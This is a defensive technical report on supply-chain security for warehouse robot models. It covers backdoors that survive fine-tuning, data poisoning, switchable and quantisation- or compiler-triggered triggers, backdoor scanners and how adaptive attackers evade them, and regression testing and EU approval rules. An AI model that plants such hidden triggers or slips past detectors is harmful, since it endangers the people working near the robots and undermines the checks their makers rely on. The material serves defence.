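Loading a model file can be dangerous because some formats can contain instructions that the computer then carries out. Pickle, a common format for saving Python data, has this risk, and PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, inherits it. An engineer who loads a malicious file just to try it out could give an attacker access to the maker's training servers before any robot has received the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research showing that people continued to upload such files to popular sharing sites without the sites' security checks flagging them.

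Safer formats, such as safetensors, store weights as plain numbers, with no place for instructions. The maker can enforce their use with a loader policy, a rule that its software opens only approved formats. In the GPT-OSS-20B trial by Nathanson and colleagues, their policy blocked an unsafe PyTorch file. They prepared the unsafe file and the altered byte themselves, so the trial confirms that the checks work as designed but does not estimate how many real attacks they would stop.

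A safe format for weights does not protect against code that comes with them, such as installation scripts. An attacker can also hide behaviour in the model's architecture, the program that determines how the model combines its inputs and weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) considers an attacker who changes this program before release, without access to the buyer's data or systems. Checking the weights alone would miss the change. The robot maker can reduce the risk by loading the weights into its own reviewed copy of the model code and by opening new files on an isolated machine. It should be equally careful with formats that store a model's structure as well as its weights. Nathanson and colleagues allowed one such format, ONNX, but they list the custom operations it can include as a possible route for an attack.

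### Provenance of weights and training data

A provenance record for the public base model should list the datasets and training code, with a hash for each, and name the organisation that carried out each step. The maker can check that the hashes match published files and that no step is missing. Signed statements are better than a web page because the maker can later prove who issued them, but a supplier can still sign a false statement.

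Much of this information is hard to verify. When Nathanson and colleagues tried an AI bill of materials on their laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, they found that many entries rested on publishers' statements that outsiders could not confirm. They recommended giving the source and a level of confidence for each entry, which would let the robot maker see how much of the base model's history depends on the publisher's word.

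Training data needs checking because an attacker may need to alter very little of it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports hijacking robot models by poisoning only 1% of the training demonstrations, in tests with four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The attack aims to make the robot carry out a different, multi-step task chosen by the attacker, rather than just fail. It relies on a special training procedure, so it is more of a risk from a contractor that trains a policy for the maker than from someone who contributes a few recordings.

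At that rate, 100 recordings in a purchased set of 10,000 would be poisoned. An inspector who watched 50 at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing no poisoned recordings, and even a poisoned one might look normal. The maker would do better to record who made each batch, where and with which robot, so that it can remove a suspect batch and retrain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends testing outside data on isolated systems before using it. For higher-risk systems, it suggests training several models on different subsets of the data and investigating any that behave differently.

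### Backdoors that survive the buyer's tuning

Fine-tuning a base model on the robot maker's own clean recordings might remove a backdoor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists fine-tuning among the techniques that can reduce some poisoning, and early attacks on robot models often faded after such tuning.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes INFUSE, a backdoor attack designed to survive the buyer's tuning of the model. The attacker must control the base model before its release but needs no access to the buyer's data or tuning. INFUSE puts the backdoor in parts of the model that tuning barely changes. An everyday object in the camera's view, such as a blue mug, triggers the backdoor.

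The researchers planted the backdoor, tuned the model on clean data as a buyer would, and then tested it with and without the trigger. They did the same with BadVLA, an earlier attack.

| Model | Where they tested it | INFUSE success after clean tuning | BadVLA success after clean tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Four LIBERO task sets, simulated | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | Four LIBERO task sets, simulated | 85.9% | 45.2% |
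| SpatialVLA-4B | Four SimplerEnv tasks, simulated | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Three tabletop tasks, real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

Two other attacks had success rates of 7.8% and 27.4% on OpenVLA-7B after tuning. Zhou and colleagues present the rates before tuning in a chart, which shows that tuning sharply reduced the success of the earlier attacks, while INFUSE's success stayed high.

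"Success" here measures how much of the robot's normal performance is lost when the trigger is present. The score is reduced if the backdoor also harms performance without the trigger. On one LIBERO task set, a clean model completed 96.2% of tasks with the trigger object in view. The backdoored model completed 2.0% with the object in view and 95.6% without it, which gives a score of 96.6%.

The real-robot result needs more caution because even the clean model succeeded only 29.3% of the time. The tasks were knocking an object over, covering it with a towel and putting it in a box. With the trigger present, the backdoored model's success rate averaged about 5%. The backdoor carried over to a physical arm, but the experiment does not show how it would affect a robot reliable enough to sell. The attack also made the robot fail at its task, which is less serious than making it perform a harmful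 movement chosen by the attacker.

Published results for the BadVLA backdoor attack conflict. *BadVLA* (2025) reports average success rates of 96% to 98% before tuning, depending on the trigger, and 91% to 98% after further tuning for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7% on the same family of models. They say BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the buyer's tuning. BadVLA's own procedure freezes the model's image-processing part while training the rest, so a buyer who retrained the image-processing part might erase more of the backdoor. This could explain much of the gap, although the two tests also began with different tasks.

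A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning in an ordinary language model. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

How much tuning protects the robot maker probably depends on which weights the tuning changes. An adapter leaves the original weights in place, so the weekly learning on each robot is unlikely to remove a backdoor from the base model. INFUSE's success rate also stayed above 87% when camera images were compressed or had noise added. It was still 90.4% after up to a fifth of the model's modules were restored to undo suspicious changes.

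### Behavioural tests and backdoor scans

The maker can look for backdoors by placing many different objects in the robot's view and watching for unexpected failures. Testing 200 household and warehouse objects on 20 picking tasks would take 4,000 runs, or just under three days at a minute each. If the robot normally succeeds 95% of the time, about 200 runs would fail by chance and need repeating. This is practical, and it could expose a backdoor like INFUSE if the trigger was one of the objects tested.

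Testing combinations of objects quickly becomes impractical. The same 200 objects form 19,900 pairs, and testing every pair on the 20 tasks would take about 276 days. Simulation could shorten this, but only if the simulated objects look enough like real ones to activate the backdoor.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, studied backdoors that would be particularly hard to find by testing. These backdoors can require several conditions at once, and a particular instruction switches some of them off. A tester could therefore present part of the trigger and see the robot work normally. The attack requires altering training demonstrations, and the researchers altered 20% of them in most tests. Two designs succeeded 63% to 71% of the time on recorded data from SO-100 robot arms. All three designs were tested with OpenVLA on the simulated LIBERO tasks, where they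 succeeded 24% to 55% of the time.

Detection results are mixed. One general method for spotting unusual actions flagged 96% to 98% of cases of an earlier attack but only 1% to 18% of cases of the two new designs. Two other detectors caught both new designs on the SO-100 data. For the LIBERO tests, the paper gives conflicting accounts of which detectors worked. The threat to a working robot remains untested, because the SO-100 attack success rates come from comparing predicted actions with the attacker's target on 100 recorded frames, and the physical demonstration followed a script instead of using a poisoned model.

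Scanners can add to these tests, but they differ widely in what they check. Many search a model file for malicious code, as antivirus software does. They can catch a dangerous pickle file but don't check what the model has learned. Backdoor scanners look for traces of a trigger in the weights or the model's output.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack is a backdoor scanner for language models. It tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training, then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. At that detection rate, a clean scan would cut the odds of such a backdoor about eightfold. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm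 rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

This approach also depends on the model revealing its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this by sampling 512 outputs from a model with a hidden behaviour, and only one was related to that behaviour. The paper's proposed method, which compares two models, made that output stand out.

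Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that a scan of a model's weights could often recover part of a trigger phrase without running the model. But when the attacker adapted to the scan, it recovered none of the triggers in 16 cases, and the attacker gave up nothing to avoid it. A maker should therefore assume that a capable attacker has already tried the published scanners. Nathanson and colleagues likewise treat the results of their backdoor probes as signals for further investigation, not as certification.

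All of these scanners look for triggers in language models, but a robot's trigger may be an object in the camera image. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for robot models that learns the normal pattern of a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, and the maker could run it during acceptance tests. In simulated tasks new to the detector, it flagged 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs for three attacks. Four general backdoor detectors flagged between 0% and 23%.

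In simulation, TMT raised false alarms in 8.6% of normal runs for one attack. The 74% figure relied on a part of the detector that the researchers adjusted after confirming a backdoor incident on a familiar task. The other part flagged only 15% by itself, and a maker that has never seen an incident should expect results closer to that for this kind of attack.

On a real robot arm, TMT caught every triggered run with no false alarms, but the test covered only one kind of attack and two tasks, with 30 runs per task. RND, a much simpler method for spotting anomalies, did equally well. In simulation, repairing backdoored models restored the success rate on triggered tasks to 92–96%. The repair needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, so the maker must find the trigger first.

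The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on backdoors, concludes that defences are necessary at every stage of the AI supply chain. This supports having the robot maker test the base model on arrival and the quantised policy before release, since some faults appear only after quantisation.

### Keeping the approved copy

When a model passes testing, the maker should store the exact files it tested and build its products from them. Downloading the model again by name is risky because a publisher can replace the files without changing the name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping a registry of specific model versions that have passed verification and testing, and repeating both for every new version.

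The registry entry for the grasping policy should include the original download, the quantised file, the manifest and signatures, the loading software and the test results. The maker can then scan the original again when a better scanner appears, even if the publisher has deleted its copy. If someone reports a backdoor in the base model, the maker can also test the quantised file its robots use.

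### Hosted models that change without an update

None of the file checks work for the robot's speech service. The maker can request a fixed version if the supplier offers one, as OpenAI does with its dated snapshots. Suppliers eventually retire fixed versions, so the maker also needs enough notice to test and roll out the replacement. If testing takes two weeks and moving all 40 warehouses takes another four, the maker needs at least six weeks' notice. Google gave only 16 days' notice before shutting down its preview robotics model ER 1.5, which would have been too short.

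The maker should run its own checks as well as reading the supplier's announcements. It can send a fixed set of recorded inputs to the service every day and compare the results with those from the approved version. Suppose it uses 500 short voice commands and the service normally mishears about 10 of them (2%). Chance alone would usually change this count by about three from day to day. A rise to about 25 errors (5%) would be clearly outside the normal range.

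The recordings should include cases that affect security as well as accuracy. In the earlier example, a new version of the speech service began transcribing a person in the next aisle. The average error rate could improve even so, so the maker would need a separate group of faint recordings that the service should ignore. If a new version returned words for most of them, the maker would know that more people could now give the robot instructions.

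The test must use the same account settings and server region as the robots, since the supplier could serve different versions elsewhere. It can detect only changes that affect the model's output on the chosen recordings, so a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in them would go unnoticed. The single-letter probe that Chauvin and colleagues used is cheaper, but it does not show whether a change affects the robot.

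### Contract terms for suppliers

*AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), an article by the US law firm Foley, proposes contract terms for manufacturers that buy AI systems. In its example, an inspection tool starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. Without a record of the changes, the manufacturer may be unable to tell whether the cause is drift, corrupted data or an attack.

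The firm recommends requiring suppliers to provide a provenance package that covers the model's origin, training history, data sources, security tests and known limitations. Suppliers should update these records when they retrain a model, change important datasets or replace components, and give notice before a material change affects production. They should also promise that the records are materially accurate and complete, report compromised components, and allow audits if inaccurate records contribute to a failure. The contract should extend the same duties to subcontractors and specify how long suppliers must keep evidence. If a supplier will not disclose certain details, the firm suggests an independent review, deposit with a third party, or disclosure under stricter confidentiality.

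For the speech service, the definition of a material change matters most. A supplier may not consider new processors or a new graphics library worth announcing, though either can alter the transcripts. The robot maker could ask for notice of any change that may produce a different transcript from the same recording. It could also ask for a minimum notice period and the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests considering audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on training with the customer's data.

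Foley warns that a supplier's own statements may not be enough for serious litigation or a forensic investigation, so the maker should keep its daily test results as independent evidence. The terms are only proposals, and a small robot maker may have little power to negotiate with a large cloud company. If no supplier accepts adequate terms, the maker could run an openly available speech model on its own servers. It could then check the model's files and control when they change, but it would also have to maintain and secure the service.

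## Testing whether an update changes the security profile

Suppose the robot maker has tuned its grasping policy on new recordings of transparent packaging and wants to replace version 4.2 with version 4.3, which also lets workers correct the robot by voice during a pick. The maker needs to know whether the robots will be as safe and as hard to attack as before. A higher average success rate would not show this, so the maker has to compare the two versions in more detail.

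### Comparing the old and new versions

The comparison has five steps:

1. List what changed, including settings and software, by comparing the AI bills of materials for the two versions.
2. Revise the threat analysis, which sets out who could attack the robot, what they could reach and what harm could follow.
3. Run ordinary tests and adversarial tests on both versions. Adversarial tests use inputs that someone has deliberately designed to make the model fail.
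4. Compare the results case by case.
5. Record which earlier test results no longer hold.

For the third step, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite, a small set of cases that covers core tasks and past failures and stays the same between versions. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding new cases that differ from the familiar ones, which would also expose a model that does well only on the frozen suite. A maker without its own safety scenarios could start from a public set such as *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which has 66 base scenarios in 13 categories.

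For the fourth step, *RADE* also suggests measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changed. Suppose versions 4.2 and 4.3 each refuse 60 of 2,000 recorded instructions, but 4.3 carries out 20 that 4.2 refused and refuses 20 that 4.2 carried out. The measure would be 40 out of 2,000, or 2%, and someone should inspect all 40. The measure misses changes within one type of outcome, such as a robot that carries out the same instruction but grips harder.

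For the fifth step, the maker needs to have recorded what each result depended on.

| Earlier result | What it depended on | After version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds items in recorded images | Detector weights, image software | Still holds, since neither changed |
| The robot completes its test picks | Quantised policy file | Rerun |
| Altered camera images do not redirect the arm | Quantised policy file, image software | Rerun, with a new search for attacks |
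| A person in the next aisle cannot instruct the robot | Speech service version, when the robot listens | Rerun, because the robot now listens during picks |

The last row is easy to miss because the speech service has not changed. Only the revised threat analysis would show that a bystander now has more time to be heard.

### Newly failing cases

Suppose the maker tests both versions on the same 10,000 picks. Version 4.2 gets 9,500 right (95%) and version 4.3 gets 9,600 right (96%), so 4.3 still fails 400 times. If 4.2 also failed those 400 picks, the update has broken nothing. But 4.2 may have got all 400 right, in which case 4.3 fixed all 500 of the old failures and introduced 400 new ones, or 4% of all picks. Accuracy rises by one percentage point in both cases.

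Researchers call these cases negative flips, and *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them as a share of all test cases. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out that this share cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which is 4% in the example.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips (correct answers that became wrong) in real updates to small, openly available language models. They report flips as a share of previously correct answers, which gives somewhat higher figures than a share of all cases.

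| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (coding) | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | GSM8K (maths) | +9.2 points | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K (maths) | +12.7 points | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |

Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses by the old model. Lucky guessing does not explain the losses on the coding tests, where a program has to run correctly to pass.

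Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that would predict which answers an update would break, such as the new model having low confidence in its answer. None worked across all tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, only one of three trials gave a clear net gain. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that negative flips can include cases where a model was highly confident. The robot maker therefore can't limit its comparison to the picks on which version 4.2 had low confidence.

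*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together still leads to a high rate of negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong.

An update is especially likely to change behaviour that the written instructions do not specify. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases, though most updates left behaviour stable or improved it. Large falls were almost twice as common for requirements that the instructions did not mention. The maker should therefore write down any useful behaviour it has not specified, and test for it.

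Security can regress in the same way. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied seven image classifiers trained to resist slightly altered images. They tried to alter each of 2,000 test images so that each model would misclassify it. Replacing a model with a more robust one still made roughly 2% to 6% of the images newly vulnerable to attack. In one update, the number of vulnerable images fell from 831 to 813, but the old model had resisted attack on 126 of those 813.

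Angioni and colleagues also tried training the new model to agree with the old one wherever the old one was right. In the same update, this cut ordinary negative flips from 3.34% of images to 1.20%, but it raised the share of images open to attack from 40.65% to 66.1%. A maker that tracked only ordinary failures would have seen an improvement. The researchers searched for new attacks on each model. The robot maker should do the same, because replaying old attack images would miss attacks that work only on version 4.3. The test images were tiny and the attacks altered pixels directly, so the percentages may not apply to a robot's camera.

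To allow for chance, the maker can borrow a rule from *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026). The researchers ran each candidate policy and a reference policy on the same scenarios and counted gains and losses. They accepted a candidate only if the evidence supported the claim that it was no more than five percentage points worse. Suppose 1,000 paired picks with versions 4.2 and 4.3 produce 30 gains and 20 losses. Chance alone would typically shift the difference by about seven, so a lead of 10 is weak evidence of improvement. The maker should still inspect the 20 losses. If the robot no longer stops for a hand in one of them, the maker should not base the release decision on the average.

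### Safeguards weakened by harmless fine-tuning

Version 4.3 was fine-tuned on harmless recordings, but even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, such as its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues showed this for language models in 2023. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that attempts to get harmful answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after tuning on maths problems, sentiment labelling and program code.

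Screening the training data does not reliably prevent an update from weakening safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) explains that filters can remove openly harmful examples but tend to miss harmless ones that also weaken safeguards. It cites research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small part of the weights, so later training can easily disturb its effects. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), earlier researchers traced the greatest safety losses to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which reviewers are unlikely to remove.

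Further training on harmless data does not reliably repair a model that narrow tuning has made unsafe. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), such training only partly restored the model. In one example, a score for harmful behaviour fell from 95 to 55.

With robots, it is harder to tell a safeguard from a lack of skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated tasks that need the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. The researchers tuned four robot models on safe tasks only and compared each model early and late in training. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers saw the same pattern on a physical Franka arm running one of the models, π0.

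This differs from the language-model findings because the robot models may have had no safeguard to lose. Tuning improved their movements but did not teach them when to stay still. If version 4.2 of the picking robots' software never put a spray can on a heater, that might be only because it kept dropping the can. Version 4.3 has a better grip, so the maker needs to repeat the test. It should also count near misses. Chen and colleagues did this by recording separately whether the arm approached the hazard, reached a nearly irreversible point, or finished the task.

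The two remedies tested both had weaknesses. A second model that could block dangerous actions failed to recognize some of them. Adding examples of refusal to the training data led models to rely on surface patterns when safe and dangerous scenes looked alike.

Tuning a model for movement can also erase knowledge that a robot needs to behave safely. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) tested whether models could match an instruction to the right printed board in simulated scenes. The robot model OpenVLA scored 0.24 on public information signs and 0.29 on traffic signs, while the vision-language model it came from scored 0.62 and 0.48. Both scored 0.69 on colours, perhaps because colour is useful for picking things up.

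*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports a more extreme loss. After a model was trained on robot movements alone, its score on a test of general visual understanding fell from 88.87% to 0.04%, and mixing in an equal amount of general image data did not prevent the decline. The model may have stopped giving usable answers in words, so the near-zero score is weak evidence about what the robot can still see. If a warehouse expects its robots to obey "do not stack" labels, the maker should test whether they still do after every round of tuning.

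### Weaknesses that appear after quantisation

The robots will run a quantised copy of version 4.3, which may behave differently from the original. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation usually weakens a language model's safeguards, although storing weights in 4 bits has sometimes preserved or improved its trustworthiness. The maker can't predict from tests on the original whether quantisation will weaken or strengthen the copy's safeguards.

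Robot models are sensitive to rounding because small errors affect movement. *QVLA* (2026) found that quantisation methods taken from language models significantly reduced robot performance, while a method designed around the robot's actions could outperform the original model. In *Lite VLA* (2025), quantising one particular layer made the outputs of a small robot model unstable on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. *ActQuant* (2026) warns that a quantised policy can fail in subtly different ways from its 16-bit original, especially on inputs unlike those used to set up the quantisation.

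An attacker can also exploit quantisation. Rounding turns many slightly different weights into the same value, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical once quantised. An attacker can therefore publish a model that looks harmless at full precision but is malicious when quantised. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated an early attack of this kind, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended it to language models that people download and quantise themselves. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that coarser rounding can give the attacker more freedom to hide the behaviour, though this also depends on the model and the quantisation method.

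*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) measured how weight precision affects a hidden trigger in small image classifiers. The trigger worked 14.8% of the time with 32-bit weights and more than 90% of the time with 8-bit weights. The 32-bit model's accuracy on normal images was about 83%, the same as a comparison model's, so an ordinary accuracy test before conversion would not have revealed anything unusual.

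Compilation, like quantisation, can change a model's security. Makers often run a model through a compiler, a program that rearranges the model's calculations to suit a particular processor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes tests with six models and three compilers, in which the models behaved normally before compilation and responded to a trigger every time afterwards. The researchers also found natural triggers in 31 of 100 real-world models, which suggests that compilation can create weaknesses without an attacker's help.

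The maker should therefore run its release tests on the exact file it will install, after quantisation and compilation, using the robot's own processor and software. Because it has two generations of robot computer, it needs to test two files. Testing the model before conversion is still useful for rejecting a bad version early and for finding out whether a fault came from training or conversion.

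Published results often fall short of this standard. *LoopQ* (2026) audited four releases of quantised robot models and found that three only simulated quantisation, using full-precision arithmetic. It also ran two models with genuine low-bit weights on a data-centre processor. They used less memory, but every configuration was slower than the 16-bit original. This affects safety because a policy that reacts later may hit something the original would have avoided. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that changing how often a robot updates its movements alters the system under evaluation.

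### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the maker wants to claim that version 4.3 drops fewer than one item in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no drops in *n* independent picks would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at about 3,000 picks, so 3,000 picks without a drop support the claim at 95% confidence. When there are no drops, dividing three by the number of picks gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the drop rate. If the robot drops one item, the maker needs about 4,700 picks in total to support the same claim.

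| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 | 1 hour |
| 1% | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 3 weeks |

Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high. If each of the 5,000 robots makes 1,000 picks a day, the fleet would have 5,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable for dropped boxes but would be intolerable for collisions with people, so the maker also needs protection that does not depend on the model, such as a limit on the arm's force.

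Robot studies often use far fewer trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that 10 successes in 10 trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%. *Physical AI* puts the lower limit on the true success rate for 20 successes in 20 trials at 83.2%. It also estimates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. Stopping once the evidence is clear can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%.

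These calculations assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this condition in simulation by starting every trial from a fresh random state, but a warehouse test can't reset everything. *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up, the same operator or continuous running may make trials dependent. Suppose the 3,000 picks cover only 30 kinds of item, 100 times each. If failures depend mainly on the kind of item, the maker has effectively tested 30 cases, which support only a claim that fewer than about 10% of items cause trouble. The trials also need to resemble real use, because tests on clean boxes under bright laboratory lights reveal little about handling torn shrink-wrap in a dim aisle.

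A robot could succeed in all 3,000 realistic trials and still have a backdoor. If the trigger were a particular mug that appeared in one scene in 100,000, there would be a 97% chance that none of the trials included it. An attacker could then put the mug in front of every robot. The calculation estimates how often failures happen when nobody is trying to cause them, so the maker still needs the backdoor checks it used on the supplier's model.

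### Full retesting, partial retesting and urgent patches

A full retest of version 4.3 might include 3,000 ordinary picks and the 4,000 runs with unfamiliar objects from the backdoor tests. At a minute each, these tests take about five days on one robot running continuously. The maker can test both computer generations at once, but it also needs staff to search for attacks and review the changed cases. A week per update is a reasonable estimate for a company of this size.

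| Approach | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retest everything | About a week for each update | Useful fixes wait, and the maker may release them less often |
| Test only what changed | A few hours for a small change | A change affects a part that the maker did not test |
| Hold security patches until model tests finish | A week or more of exposure to a known flaw | An attacker uses the flaw while the maker is testing |

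Partial testing works only if the maker knows which parts depend on one another. Changing the detector's confidence setting alters the grasping policy's input, so the policy's tests must run again even though its file is the same. For software that passes each request through several language-model steps, *AI Assurance* (2026) similarly recommends checking every step again when the model changes.

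The maker cannot choose when its speech supplier changes a model. *AI Assurance* says that providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so a robot with five years of support could face three to five forced changes. Each change needs the same comparison as an update from the maker. Suppliers can also change models without notice. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the service, though chance variation could also explain a single failure.

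Holding back security patches is usually the worst option. Suppose someone finds a flaw in the robot's wireless software. If the maker delays the patch a week for unrelated model tests, 5,000 robots stay exposed for another week. If it bundles the patch with version 4.3 and the policy fails its tests, the delay could last much longer.

The maker can instead release the patch separately after a short check. The maker runs 1,000 stored inputs through the models on a robot of each generation, before and after the patch, and compares the outputs and running times. If both match and the patch has not replaced any software that the models use, the maker can send it out and finish the remaining tests afterwards, using a staged rollout to limit the damage from anything the check missed. If the outputs differ, the maker should rerun the tests for the affected models and meanwhile reduce the risk,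 perhaps by switching off the vulnerable wireless feature.

The full retest is justified whenever the weights, the quantisation or the processor changes, because each can change the model's behaviour on any input. For changes to settings, the maker can run the frozen suite and the tests that depend on the setting. Legal approval depends on different criteria, so even a small change that passes every test may need new approval before release.

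## Working out whether a change needs new approval

Whether a change needs new approval depends mainly on whether the product is still the one that its maker or a regulator assessed. Suppose the robot maker has three changes ready: a patch for the robot's wireless software, version 4.3 of the grasping policy, and a switch that turns on field learning in a batch of robots it sold with learning disabled.

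In the EU, approval usually means a conformity assessment, in which the maker shows that its product meets the legal requirements. Makers can do this themselves for most products, but riskier categories need an outside body. The picking robot is neither a medical device nor a road vehicle, so the rows for those regimes describe a surgical robot or a car with a similar model instead.

| Regime | Security patch | Version 4.3 | Switching on field learning |
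|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No new assessment if it only lowers risk | Probably a new assessment, because of the new voice feature | Probably a new assessment, unless the original one covered learning |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Normally nothing | New assessment if an unplanned hazard calls for new protection | Same test, with an outside body if the learning system performs a safety function |
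| EU AI Act (high-risk systems only) | Normally nothing | New assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance, or if the purpose changes | Nothing new if the original assessment fixed the changes in advance |
| US medical device rules | Usually no new submission | Often a new submission, unless an authorised plan covers the change | Same |
| UN vehicle rules | Records, but normally no new approval | Extended or new approval if approved features change | No clear fit |
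| NIST guidance | No approval; inform customers | No approval; inform customers | No approval; inform customers |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products that connect to a device or network, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. An annex reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, requires makers to list at least the top-level dependencies in a common machine-readable format. CISA's baseline goes further and includes the components inside other components.

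The same annex requires makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from new features. Releasing the wireless patch separately from version 4.3 is therefore a legal duty as well as good practice.

The European Commission adopted guidance on the EU Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. According to law firm Orrick's summary of the guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), security updates must continue for at least five years unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. The period has to reflect expected use, so a robot that warehouses normally keep for eight years would need about eight years of fixes.

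Under recital 40 of the Act, the maker can limit security updates to the latest version if customers can move to that version free of charge and without paying for new hardware. If version 4.3 ran only on the newer robot computer, the maker would have to keep patching the last version that ran on the older one.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a product needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(30) defines this as a change after sale that affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, whether a change qualifies depends on its effect, not its version number or the amount of code. Even adding a persistent login could count, because it can expose new data.

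The wireless patch is the easiest of the three to classify. Recital 39 excludes security updates that lower risk without changing the product's purpose, even if they change how some functions work. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes the final guidance partly because it makes routine fixes less likely to create disproportionate compliance work.

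The maker should consider the two changes in version 4.3 separately. Retraining on transparent packaging does not alter the robot's purpose, and if tests show no increase in cybersecurity risk, the maker has a good argument that this change needs no new assessment. That argument is weaker for the voice-correction feature. Recital 39 gives a new input element as an example of a feature that can increase risk, and voice correction would give a bystander in the next aisle more time to instruct the robot. Releasing the feature together with a security fix would not help, because under the recital it does not matter whether the two are combined. The maker could release the retrained policy first and add the voice feature later with its own assessment.

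It could also test the voice feature before that assessment. Recital 37 allows makers to release unfinished software for testing if they assess the risk first, keep it available only as long as the test requires, and do not force customers to install it. One willing warehouse could therefore use a trial version for a few weeks.

Orrick explains that when a product needs a new assessment, the maker need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for anything the modification leaves unaffected. This is another reason to record what each test result depends on. The maker must keep its risk assessment and technical documentation current with every update, including those that are not substantial.

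Switching on field learning is probably a substantial modification if the original risk assessment assumed fixed weights. Learning gives people at the site a new way to influence the robot, which raises the cybersecurity risk. The maker would do better to include learning in the risk assessment before the first sale, even if it ships the robots with learning off.

Covering a change in the initial risk assessment would strengthen the maker's position without making it certain. Recital 38 describes a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not foresee in that assessment. But recital 39 applies this condition to changes of purpose, not to increases in risk, and the definition in Article 3(30) doesn't mention whether the maker foresaw the change. The maker would therefore have to argue that the original assessment already included the risk, so it had not increased.

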